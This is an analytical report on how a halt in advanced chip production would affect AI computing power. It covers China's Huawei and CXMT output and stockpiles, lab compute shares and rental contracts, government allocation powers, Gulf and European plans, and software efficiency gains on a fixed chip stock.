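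That casts some doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. Part of Huawei's HBM supply may instead come from old foreign stockpiles or smuggling. The forecast that Chinese HBM will support Ascends equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s in 2027 assumes that CXMT ends 2026 at 30,000 wafers a month and keeps that pace throughout 2027. If CXMT is a year behind that plan, the figure would be about 120,000.

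### Other Chinese designers

Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren and others also design AI chips. Some of the designs are good. Iluvatar CoreX reports that its Tiangai 300 beats Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). Iluvatar CoreX ran those benchmarks itself, and they don't measure how many chips it can make.

Manufacturing is a shared limit for China's AI chip designers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 designers competing for SMIC's 7nm production lines. These designers also compete with Huawei for CXMT's memory.

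Epoch AI assumes Huawei makes about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, so other Chinese chipmakers would add a quarter to Huawei's output, or 220,000 H100e in 2026. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Bernstein Research expects Huawei to have about 50% of the market in 2026, AMD 12% and Nvidia 8%. That leaves 30% for everyone else, which implies they would add more than half of Huawei's output. On these two estimates, China would produce between 1.1 and 1.4 million H100e in 2026, including chips with foreign memory.

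### The Horinger data centre

Production estimates reveal little about how China uses its chips, so Epoch AI studied satellite images of Huawei's Horinger campus, one of the largest in the country. Four of its buildings have the dense cooling equipment that AI chips require. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units, then worked out how much heat they could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred, coloured traces of moving fans showed which buildings were running.

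Three buildings were in operation at Horinger, with room for about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these equal 81,000 H100e, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI searched other Chinese sites and found only two that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The study supports the production figures less than it seems to, because Epoch AI could see the cooling equipment but not the chips, and inferred what was in the racks from its own estimates of Huawei's sales. The study is at least compatible with the production figures, since Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026 and Horinger would have taken 11% of them.

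The whole campus holds less than 2% of China's installed stock of about 5 million H100e. If China's other large sites are no bigger, a Chinese developer would have to link many data centres over long distances to train a model on a million H100e, whereas an American developer could use a single campus.

Growth at Horinger is slow by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that a fourth building will raise capacity to 104,000 H100e in December and a fifth will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028. The site's computers draw 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Electricity is plentiful in China, so owners there would have little reason to switch off inefficient chips during a halt.

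### What is left of the stores

Huawei's output so far has relied heavily on parts it stockpiled before export controls cut off the supply. It obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through intermediaries, including the chip designer Sophgo, in violation of American controls. By the end of March 2026 it had sold about 907,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 600,000 910Bs, which have one. Those chips contain 2.4 million dies, and making them would have used about 3 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

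The TSMC dies would have run out at about that time if Huawei had used nothing else. SMIC supplied some of the dies, so the TSMC stock would have lasted a little longer. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the middle of 2026. If the halt came in December 2026, the stock would probably be gone already, but this would make little difference to China because SMIC can already make more dies than the memory supply can use.

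The HBM store mattered more. Chinese companies bought 13 million foreign stacks before the controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung sold 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of 2025. Epoch AI found that Huawei began 2026 with enough HBM for 280,000 chips, and its model has Huawei using the last of it in this year's production. On either estimate, the HBM store would last weeks at most after a halt. Any stacks left would be HBM2E, an older type that does not fit the 950DT.

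Finished chips are scarce too. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei gave up selling Ascend chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply. Huawei is therefore unlikely to have a large stock of unsold chips.

China's remaining stockpile is of chipmaking equipment. Chinese chipmakers rush to order equipment whenever new export controls approach, because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American rules six months late or never. Patel and colleagues describe purchases large enough for years of expansion, and report that CXMT stockpiled several years' worth of tools in 2024. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year and has set up a company, SiCarrier, to copy foreign designs.

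Without foreign spare parts, the factories could plausibly keep production near normal for one to three years, but this is a guess. A DUV machine needs replacement parts for its laser and lenses, and trained engineers to service it. SMIC has had reason to store parts since at least 2020, when the United States first restricted its suppliers, and the machines that Zhao described as waiting for matching tools could be stripped for parts. Chemicals could run out sooner. The light-sensitive coating for wafers comes mainly from Japan and typically keeps for six months to a year, so a complete Japanese embargo might cut output of the most advanced chips within a year, unless Chinese substitutes improved quickly.

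### Imports and rentals that would end

China would lose less in legal imports than it would have two years ago. Bernstein put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 66% in 2024 and 54% in 2025. In the spring of 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company's share had "dropped to zero", and Tom's Hardware reported in *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* that regulation had stalled H200 sales. If the H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong are still there when a halt begins, the Chinese government could gain about 600,000 H100e by letting them in. That is more than Huawei can make in a year from Chinese parts. AMD's sales in China, which Bernstein expected to exceed Nvidia's in 2026, would end because TSMC also makes AMD's chips.

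The drop in smuggling would be a bigger loss for China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggling brought in nearly as much computing power in 2025 as Huawei can now make without foreign memory. Smugglers could still divert existing chips, but the owners would be holding on to them.

Chinese companies also have many of their designs made in Taiwan. Xiaomi's and Oppo's phone processors come from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei still gets its server processors and the switches that connect Ascends from there through shell companies. After a halt, all these products would need production capacity at SMIC. Phone processors would probably be cut first. The switches are a more serious problem, because Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting very large numbers of them, up to 8,192 in its newest system. Patel and colleagues think Huawei has stored switches, but don't estimate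 how many.

In a war, Chinese developers would also lose access to the chips they rent abroad. After an earthquake, they might keep their rental contracts, but American developers short of chips would bid for the same machines.

### Output in case A and case C

These parts give a rough range for China's yearly production after a halt. Each figure covers Huawei, with a quarter added for other designers, and assumes that SMIC keeps supplying dies and that Huawei keeps making 950PRs at this year's rate.

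| Assumption about Chinese HBM | H100e a year, all Chinese designers |
|---|---|
| CXMT stays at its average for 2026 | 0.6 million |
| CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month and stops expanding | 1.1 million |
| CXMT expands as planned, output in 2028 | 1.7 million |

In case A, China can reasonably be expected to make 0.6 to 1.1 million H100e in 2027, and possibly 1.7 million in 2028 if Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling it chipmaking machines. At the middle retirement rate of 5%, its fleet would lose about 250,000 H100e in the first year, leaving net growth of 7% to 17%. The world's stock had been more than doubling each year. Domestic production would more than replace the retired chips, but it would provide only part of the growth that Chinese developers had counted on.

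South Korea's surplus HBM could raise China's output more than anything CXMT does, because SMIC would have spare dies and China would have spare packaging capacity. Only export controls would keep the memory out. If enforcement were weak for a single month, Chinese buyers could repeat the rush of December 2024 and obtain 7 million stacks, this time of a type that fits the 950DT. At four stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei could then build 1.4 million more chips, equivalent to 700,000 H100e, which could double China's output for a year.

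Case C removes the hedge, but how quickly depends on what stops the factories. Bombing would end production at once and destroy the unfinished wafers, which are most of a year's output because each chip takes eight months to make. Under an embargo, SMIC could finish the wafers it had started and keep producing until it ran out of chemicals or spare parts, so China might make almost as many chips in the first year as in case A.

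After that, China would depend on its installed chips, as the United States would, but it would have only about a seventh as many. War would also wear them out faster. At the high retirement rate of 15%, China would lose 750,000 H100e in the first year, which is more than the lower estimate of what its factories could make if they were still running.

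## Who gets the remaining computing power: labs, cloud companies and smaller states

Factories in Arizona and China would add little computing power in the first years of a halt, so a developer that needed more would have to get it from another user. Chip ownership is a poor guide to which developers would succeed in getting it. A few large technology companies own most of the chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, rent nearly all the chips they use. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but use about half of them for other business.

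### What the five largest labs use

A frontier lab is a developer of the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates how much computing power each lab has for research, training and serving users, whoever owns the chips. The first two columns of figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the last column is a rough extrapolation to the present.

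| Lab | Supplier | H100e, December 2025 | 90% range | H100e, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | about 7 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | about 4 million |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | about 5 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, plus some rented chips | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | about 2.5 million |
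| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | about 0.9 million |

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the power draw of each Nvidia model and the mix of models Nvidia had sold. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100 equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

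The estimate of Anthropic's computing power starts from 1.4 gigawatts, a number from a memo OpenAI wrote for investors. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, so Epoch AI allows for more error. Satellite and company data on one site, the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, support the estimate's general size. The campus held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025.

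Google does not say how much of its fleet goes to its lab, DeepMind. It does say that about half of its AI computing power goes to Google Cloud, which serves business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

**DeepMind's share = ½ × 35% + ½ × 57% ≈ 46%**

Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, so DeepMind's share comes to 1.6 million. Because the two percentages are largely guesswork, DeepMind's range is the widest of the five.

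The extrapolation to December 2026 assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic each quadruple their computing power in a year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, and each dollar now buys more computing power. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put each of the two labs at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. For DeepMind and Meta, the extrapolation assumes 2.5-fold growth, in line with the world's stock.

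SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the exception because its parent company, SpaceX, has started renting out its chips. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. In October, Google was due to start paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI also counts as about 280,000 H100e. Anthropic has since expanded its deal, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) estimates that its two SpaceX contracts will be worth about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything. At Google's price, that would pay for about 940,000 H100e.

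Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e by early 2027. With Colossus 1, SpaceX would have about 2.1 million, nearly four times its total at the end of 2025. Excluding the chips for Anthropic and Google, about 0.9 million would be left for its own lab, up from 0.6 million a year earlier.

### Rents and contracts in a shortage

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, yet it is paying a competitor the equivalent of about $4.50 an hour for each H100e. A one-year contract for an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 on longer contracts in 2025, so Google is paying two to four times those prices.

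The market for computing power would be tight from the first day of a halt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays an estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the supply that the world's chips could serve is growing three- to fourfold. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes how labs short of chips limit each customer's use, raise prices, do less research, train smaller models or offer a worse product. Anthropic, for example, tightened limits on the use of its Claude models at peak hours.

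A long contract would protect a tenant from rising rents for some years. Large deals typically run for five years, according to SemiAnalysis. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, so only about a quarter of it is more than a year old. If every contract runs for five years from the day the chips start work, OpenAI's contracts would expire as follows.

| Years after the halt | Share of OpenAI's present computing power no longer under contract |
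|---|---|
| 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% |

OpenAI could get through a three-year halt with almost no disruption, paying rents agreed when chips were plentiful. In the fifth year, it would have to renegotiate contracts for three quarters of its capacity with cloud companies that knew it had no alternative. If machines failed and there were no spares, cloud companies might also favour customers who paid more, unless the contracts specified whose capacity would be cut first.

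Contracts for future capacity offer no such protection. Anthropic owes three cloud companies at least $276 billion, even if it leaves the capacity unused, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google is owed about $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion. A week later, a new version of Anthropic's IPO filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. Only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year after September 2026, according to *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026).

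Most of these commitments are for later years, so they depend largely on chips that TSMC has yet to make. Anthropic pays as the cloud companies deliver capacity, so if they had no chips to install, it would save the money but would not get the computing power. Owning data centres would not help either. Anthropic plans to set up its own (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but it has hardly begun. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

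Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, worries that demand will fall and Anthropic will still have to pay for its chips as customers leave. A halt in advanced chip production would remove most of that risk, because customers would find little spare capacity at other labs and a contract to rent working chips at last year's price would be worth more than it cost.

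Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX give it much less secure access to chips than a five-year lease would. The first runs to May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors reads the amended filing as allowing notice from January 2027 on one contract and from March on the other. On that reading, if a halt began now, SpaceX could take back all the chips under both contracts by the end of May 2027.

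By the estimates above, Anthropic would then lose about a fifth of its computing power, and SpaceXAI could roughly double its own. SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year in rent, so it might prefer to threaten notice to raise the price. In its filing, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX describes its data centres as serving both its own models and outside customers, so either choice would fit its plans.

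Google is in a similar position, though its contracts seem to be firmer. It rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it through DeepMind, and could keep more capacity for DeepMind as customers' contracts ran out. If DeepMind's share of Google's fleet rose from 46% to 70%, it would have about 50% more computing power without any new chips. OpenAI's suppliers have less reason to keep capacity for themselves. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly for its cloud business, and CoreWeave's business is renting chips out. Microsoft has an AI lab, but Epoch AI considers it much less advanced than Google's.

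### Taking chips from advertising and other customers

Epoch AI estimated that the five labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the chips in operation if installation takes three months, or 51% if it takes six, so the labs' share was likely but not certainly below half.

The five labs' share is probably higher now. Their extrapolated figures for December 2026 add up to about 19 million H100e, or 48% to 65% of the 30 to 40 million in operation worldwide. Taking over every other AI chip in the world would at best double the five labs' computing power, an increase OpenAI has been achieving every six months.

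The other half of the world's AI chips have many users. Meta uses roughly half of its fleet for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. Google has similar systems and rents chips to outside companies. Smaller AI developers, businesses that run freely available models, and makers of image, robotics and biology models use much of the rest.

A lab can get chips from these users only if renting to the lab is worth more to the chips' owner than serving the users. Meta's advertising business brings in over $200 billion a year, and its recommender systems used about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2025. If those systems produce a tenth of that revenue, which is only a guess, each H100e earns Meta about $2.75 an hour. At the long-contract prices of 2025, Meta would have earned less by renting these chips out than by using them, but at the $4.50 an hour that Google now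 pays SpaceX, it would gain by renting out at least the chips that improve its recommendations least.

Users who can't pay would lose access first. CNAS warns that scarcity could price researchers out. It notes that Congress approved $30 million in fiscal year 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American scientists access to computing power, and calculates that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding.

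Because labs can outbid other users, one lab's computing power could keep growing while the world's total shrank. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power, loses 5% a year (the middle retirement rate) and gets no new chips. One lab starts with 10% of the total, and its share rises by four percentage points each year.

| Year | World total | Lab's share | Lab | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
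| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 95 | 14% | 13 | 82 |
| 2 | 90 | 18% | 16 | 74 |
| 3 | 86 | 22% | 19 | 67 |
| 4 | 81 | 26% | 21 | 60 |
| 5 | 77 | 30% | 23 | 54 |

After five years the lab has 2.3 times as much computing power as at the start, and everyone else has lost 40%. The lab's growth slows from 33% in the first year to 10% in the fifth, because each percentage point it adds to its share amounts to less computing power as the total falls, and is a smaller increase relative to what the lab already has. With the high retirement rate of 15%, the lab would stop growing in the fourth year, at 1.4 times its original computing power.

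Epoch AI calculates that if the top two labs had 20% of the world's computing power and grew a third faster than the total, their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. While chip production continues, other users would not have to give up any chips in the early years, because the total is tripling annually. After a halt, every chip that a lab gained would come from another user, who would have a contract, a lobbyist or a government to defend it.

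### What governments could order

The American government could decide who gets computing power rather than leave it to the highest bidder. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to fill national defence orders before others, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The act also protects a company from damages if complying with these requirements makes it break another contract.

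These powers suit chips that are still in the supply chain. The government could order Nvidia to send its last finished chips to a military data centre and make other buyers wait. It is much less clear how the act would apply to chips that a cloud company has already rented out:

- The act's definition of "services" is broad and probably covers renting out computing power, but the government has mostly used its priority powers for physical goods.
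- A lab that trains a model under a Pentagon contract is clearly doing defence work. A lab that trains a commercial model might not be, even if officials think the country needs it to stay ahead.
- Giving one customer priority in a queue is different from evicting a tenant halfway through a five-year contract. The cloud company would be protected from a lawsuit by the tenant, but the tenant could still demand compensation from the government.

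Congress also has to renew most of the act's powers every few years. A government in a war over Taiwan would probably use the powers first and argue about these points later. If an earthquake had stopped production instead, there would be no enemy and no emergency at home, so companies would have a better chance of resisting in court.

Even a lawful order would take time to carry out. Labs write software for particular chips, and Anthropic alone uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A lab that had only used Nvidia's chips would have to adapt its software before it could move into a Trainium data centre.

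The Chinese government faces fewer legal obstacles but has much less computing power to allocate. If it gave every AI chip in the country to one lab, that lab would have about 5 million H100e, less than OpenAI may now be using.

Export licences also give the United States control over where chips go. Companies that want a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. Companies can argue that they meet this condition while factories can make more chips, but none could meet it if production stopped, because every chip sold to China would be one that an American customer could have had.

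The same logic could hurt America's allies. CNAS calls the allocation of chips "zero-sum" and wants fewer sent to China, but it recommends exporting aggressively to friendly countries, partly because American companies need data centres there. After a halt, American companies would have more data-centre space than chips to put in it, so this reason to export would disappear. Washington might prefer to keep chips that allies had ordered but not yet received.

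Licences are less useful against the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI notes that the main limits on these rentals are checks for banned users and uses. To stop all such rentals, the United States would need a new rule or the cloud companies' voluntary help.

### Chips on a country's soil and chips its companies own

About 18% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, or 9 million H100e, is outside the United States and China. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (何, 2026) uses Epoch AI's import data and reports that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026, compared with 72% since 2022.

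A country may host chips that foreign companies own, and its own companies may own chips abroad. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared where activities take place with where the companies involved are headquartered, covering 47 countries and territories across the whole AI supply chain. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in that chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, including chip assembly and testing, while its own companies are linked to one position. Liu and Turobov stress that neither a headquarters nor a site gives a government control by itself.

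Much of the 9 million H100e that appear to be outside the United States and China probably belongs to American companies. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's stock. If SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American companies own another 10% (a guess), then American companies own 81% of the stock, but only 72% of it is in the United States. The other nine percentage points must be abroad, almost all of them outside China, and would make up half of the 9 million.

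In a dispute, the host country and the owner could each stop the other from using a foreign-owned data centre. The host controls the electricity, the building and staff access. The owner can lock the software remotely, delete the models and withhold spare parts. A government that seized the chips would also need engineers to run them and a useful model. It could start with freely available models, but it would not have access to the best American ones.

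Knowing that chips are in a country reveals little about who owns them or whether they are running, as Australia shows. In March 2026 it ran its first trade deficit in nine years, which *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* (Murphy, 2026) traced to a sudden surge in imports of computing equipment, apparently from Taiwan. Murphy thinks the buyer was most likely Microsoft or Amazon, although it could have been a regional data-centre company. Three months later, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) still listed Australia among the American allies with no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. The equipment may not have been running yet, or its owner may not have announced it.

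### Installed clusters and planned ones

Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana. Epoch AI puts that campus at about 670,000 H100e in mid-2026. Public lists miss many sites, though. The large data centres that Liang described account for 27% of the world's AI computing power. If the lists are equally incomplete for Europe, it could have up to 2.5 million H100e, which is less than Google alone had running at the end of 2025.

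The European Union's main answer is a plan for seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told EU leaders in November that they would cost about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The Commission has described a gigafactory as having around 100,000 advanced AI chips. If those chips were Nvidia's Blackwells, the seven would provide about 1.75 million H100e, more than twice the total at all known European sites.

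If production stopped before the chips arrived, Europe would have seven buildings and a €30 billion budget but no chips to install. At Google's price of $4.50 an hour, €30 billion would rent about 900,000 H100e for one year, or 180,000 for five years. Buying chips before the halt would have provided much more computing power for the same money.

| Place | Installed | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| European countries | known large sites below 0.7 million H100e in total | seven EU gigafactories, and gigawatt-scale projects in France |
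| Gulf states | some clusters, and Stargate UAE under construction in April 2026 | up to 5 gigawatts at Stargate UAE |
| Australia | large imports in 2026, probably for American cloud companies | gigawatt-scale projects |
| South Korea | no major known cluster in June 2026 | more than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, announced in October 2025 |
| Japan | research machines such as ABCI 3.0, with about 6,000 H200s | larger commercial data centres |

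South Korea has few clusters, but it would still have bargaining power because it makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a halt limited to Taiwan, it could trade HBM for finished chips from any new packaging line. Japan could do the same with chemicals for chip factories. Australia and the Gulf states have no comparable role in chip manufacturing, so they would rely on the chips they had already received.

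Countries that hope to attract AI companies with quick permits or cheap electricity would also lose their main advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked countries with a financial model of data centres and found that speed matters most. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest because they build fastest. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million, or more than 5% of its value. During a halt, finishing a data centre a year sooner would not help, because there would be no new chips to put in it.

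Cheap electricity gives countries little advantage even now. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models the trade in computing power for 85 countries. Because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells for about the same price everywhere, the total cost of producing computing power differs by only 12% to 20% between countries. Small differences in regulation, financing or trust can cancel that advantage. If chips became more expensive, electricity would make up an even smaller share of the cost, and chip owners would have even less reason to move their machines to countries with cheap power.

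### The Gulf states after the Iran war

The Gulf states have tried harder than most smaller states to buy a place in AI. The Middle East Institute's *The impact of the Iran war on the Gulf's grand AI plans* describes the region as having the largest build-up of computing infrastructure outside the United States and China. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in late February 2026 tested those plans.

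Iranian drones hit three Amazon data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking and payments, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. The three sites were ordinary cloud data centres, not AI clusters, but Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a campus for OpenAI still under construction.

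Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (April 2026) considered what would happen if the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, stayed closed for many more months.

| Part of the AI industry | How the war could disrupt it | Epoch AI's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | energy and helium shortages | low |
| Data centres in the United States | energy prices | low |
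| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | energy prices | medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | attacks and fear of attacks | medium to high |
| Gulf investment in AI | lost oil and gas income | high |

The United States was well protected because it produces more natural gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers could not push up American prices. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia, but even there, working AI data centres had little reason to close. Epoch AI cites an estimate that electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year in the United States, while renting the chip out brings in over $15,000.

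Josh You of Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf money could matter more than damage to data centres. Gulf investments in AI reportedly total $300 billion. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, and pipelines that avoid it were carrying only a little over 5 million. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public and hoped for Gulf investors. Josh You still did not expect the war to stop the growth of AI, because the Gulf was providing tens of billions of dollars a year to an industry that was about to spend more than $1 trillion.

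The fighting continued after that forecast. ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* later described a continuing blockade, with fewer than ten ships at a time leaving along the coast of Oman. The blockade does not undermine You's conclusions, which already assumed a long closure, but he had warned that a wider war could. Investors have not abandoned the region. CSIS reports that Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, confirmed a $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

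A halt in chip production would hurt the Gulf's plans in a way the war did not, because money alone would not solve the problem. Four Gulf countries have sovereign wealth funds worth over $5 trillion in total, enough to rebuild a bombed data centre or outlast a fall in oil income. They could also outbid most AI labs for existing chips, since renting a million H100e at $4.50 an hour costs about $39 billion a year. But most of those chips are in the United States, and moving them to the Gulf would require an American export licence.

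## What can be gained from a fixed number of chips

Outbidding another user moves chips around without adding any. Better software can make the same chips do more, and AI researchers measure the combined result as effective compute:

**effective compute = hardware × software efficiency**

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work a unit of hardware does, compared with a starting year. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the operations, efficiency doubles, and 100 chips can do the work that used to take 200.

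If a fleet of 100 chips shrinks by 10% a year while efficiency triples every year, effective compute grows 2.7-fold a year (0.9 × 3). The last column shows the same fleet without a halt, growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Year | Working chips | Efficiency | Effective compute | Effective compute without a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 3 | 270 | 750 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 730 | 5,600 |
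| 3 | 73 | 27 | 2,000 | 42,000 |

After three years, the owner has about 20 times as much effective compute as at the start, but only about a twentieth of what normal deliveries would have provided. Efficiency would have to rise by just 11% a year to make up for chips lost from the installed stock.

If a rival's software improved at the same rate, the rival would gain just as much, and a seven-to-one hardware lead would stay the same. The lead would change only if one side's software improved faster.

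### Training efficiency

The assumption that efficiency triples every year comes from research on training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is five to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

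Those gains may partly depend on growing hardware. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same years to particular inventions. The inventions they tested in small models explained less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that other inventions added a further factor of less than ten. Most of the gain they could explain came from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Its advantage over the design it replaced grows with the size of the training run.

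If that is right, part of the yearly tripling happened because labs kept training larger models, and that part would stop when their chip fleets stopped growing. The same invention would also help the owner of a large cluster more than the owner of a small one.

### Why a 13-fold fall in cost overstates software progress

The price of using models gives a much higher figure. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five standard tests fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from $0.30 a question in January 2025 to $0.0004 in less than 18 months.

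Three things determine that price:

**price of an answer = cost of an H100e-hour × H100e-hours per answer × the seller's mark-up**

Only the middle term measures software efficiency. Roodman and Bye report that AI became cheaper six times as fast as computing did. If they are comparing exponential rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of 8.5 for software and mark-ups together. Hardware may have had a larger effect, since the price of renting an H100 roughly halved each year between the summer of 2023 and October 2025, which would leave a factor of 6.5. During a halt, rents would rise and push up the price of an answer.

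Mark-ups also fell. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they offer is that the first company to reach a score can charge extra until competitors catch up. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* finds much smaller price falls for models with open licences. Any cloud company can offer those models, so sellers have little room for a mark-up from the start. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses open models for this reason, removes the effect of falling hardware prices, and estimates that software efficiency improves about threefold a year.

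In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) is more pessimistic. Zhu combined posted prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores and found that the price of a token at constant quality fell by only half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models that reason at length use more tokens. A lab short of chips could limit that reasoning, though quality would suffer somewhat. However, leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimate of the yearly rate by a factor of 1.6.

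A threefold gain each year from the same chips is a reasonable central estimate for both training and use. In a long halt, the gain could fall to 1.5-fold a year, because the easiest improvements would come first and experiments could not get larger.

### Memory and AI agents

AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, need chips with fast memory as well as fast arithmetic. Memory speed matters most while a model generates its answer, one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to fetch the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and stored data about the conversation so far from high-bandwidth memory.

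Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Each reading can serve many users. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, memory speed is the limit until about 870 people share the rack, so faster arithmetic would not help below that number.

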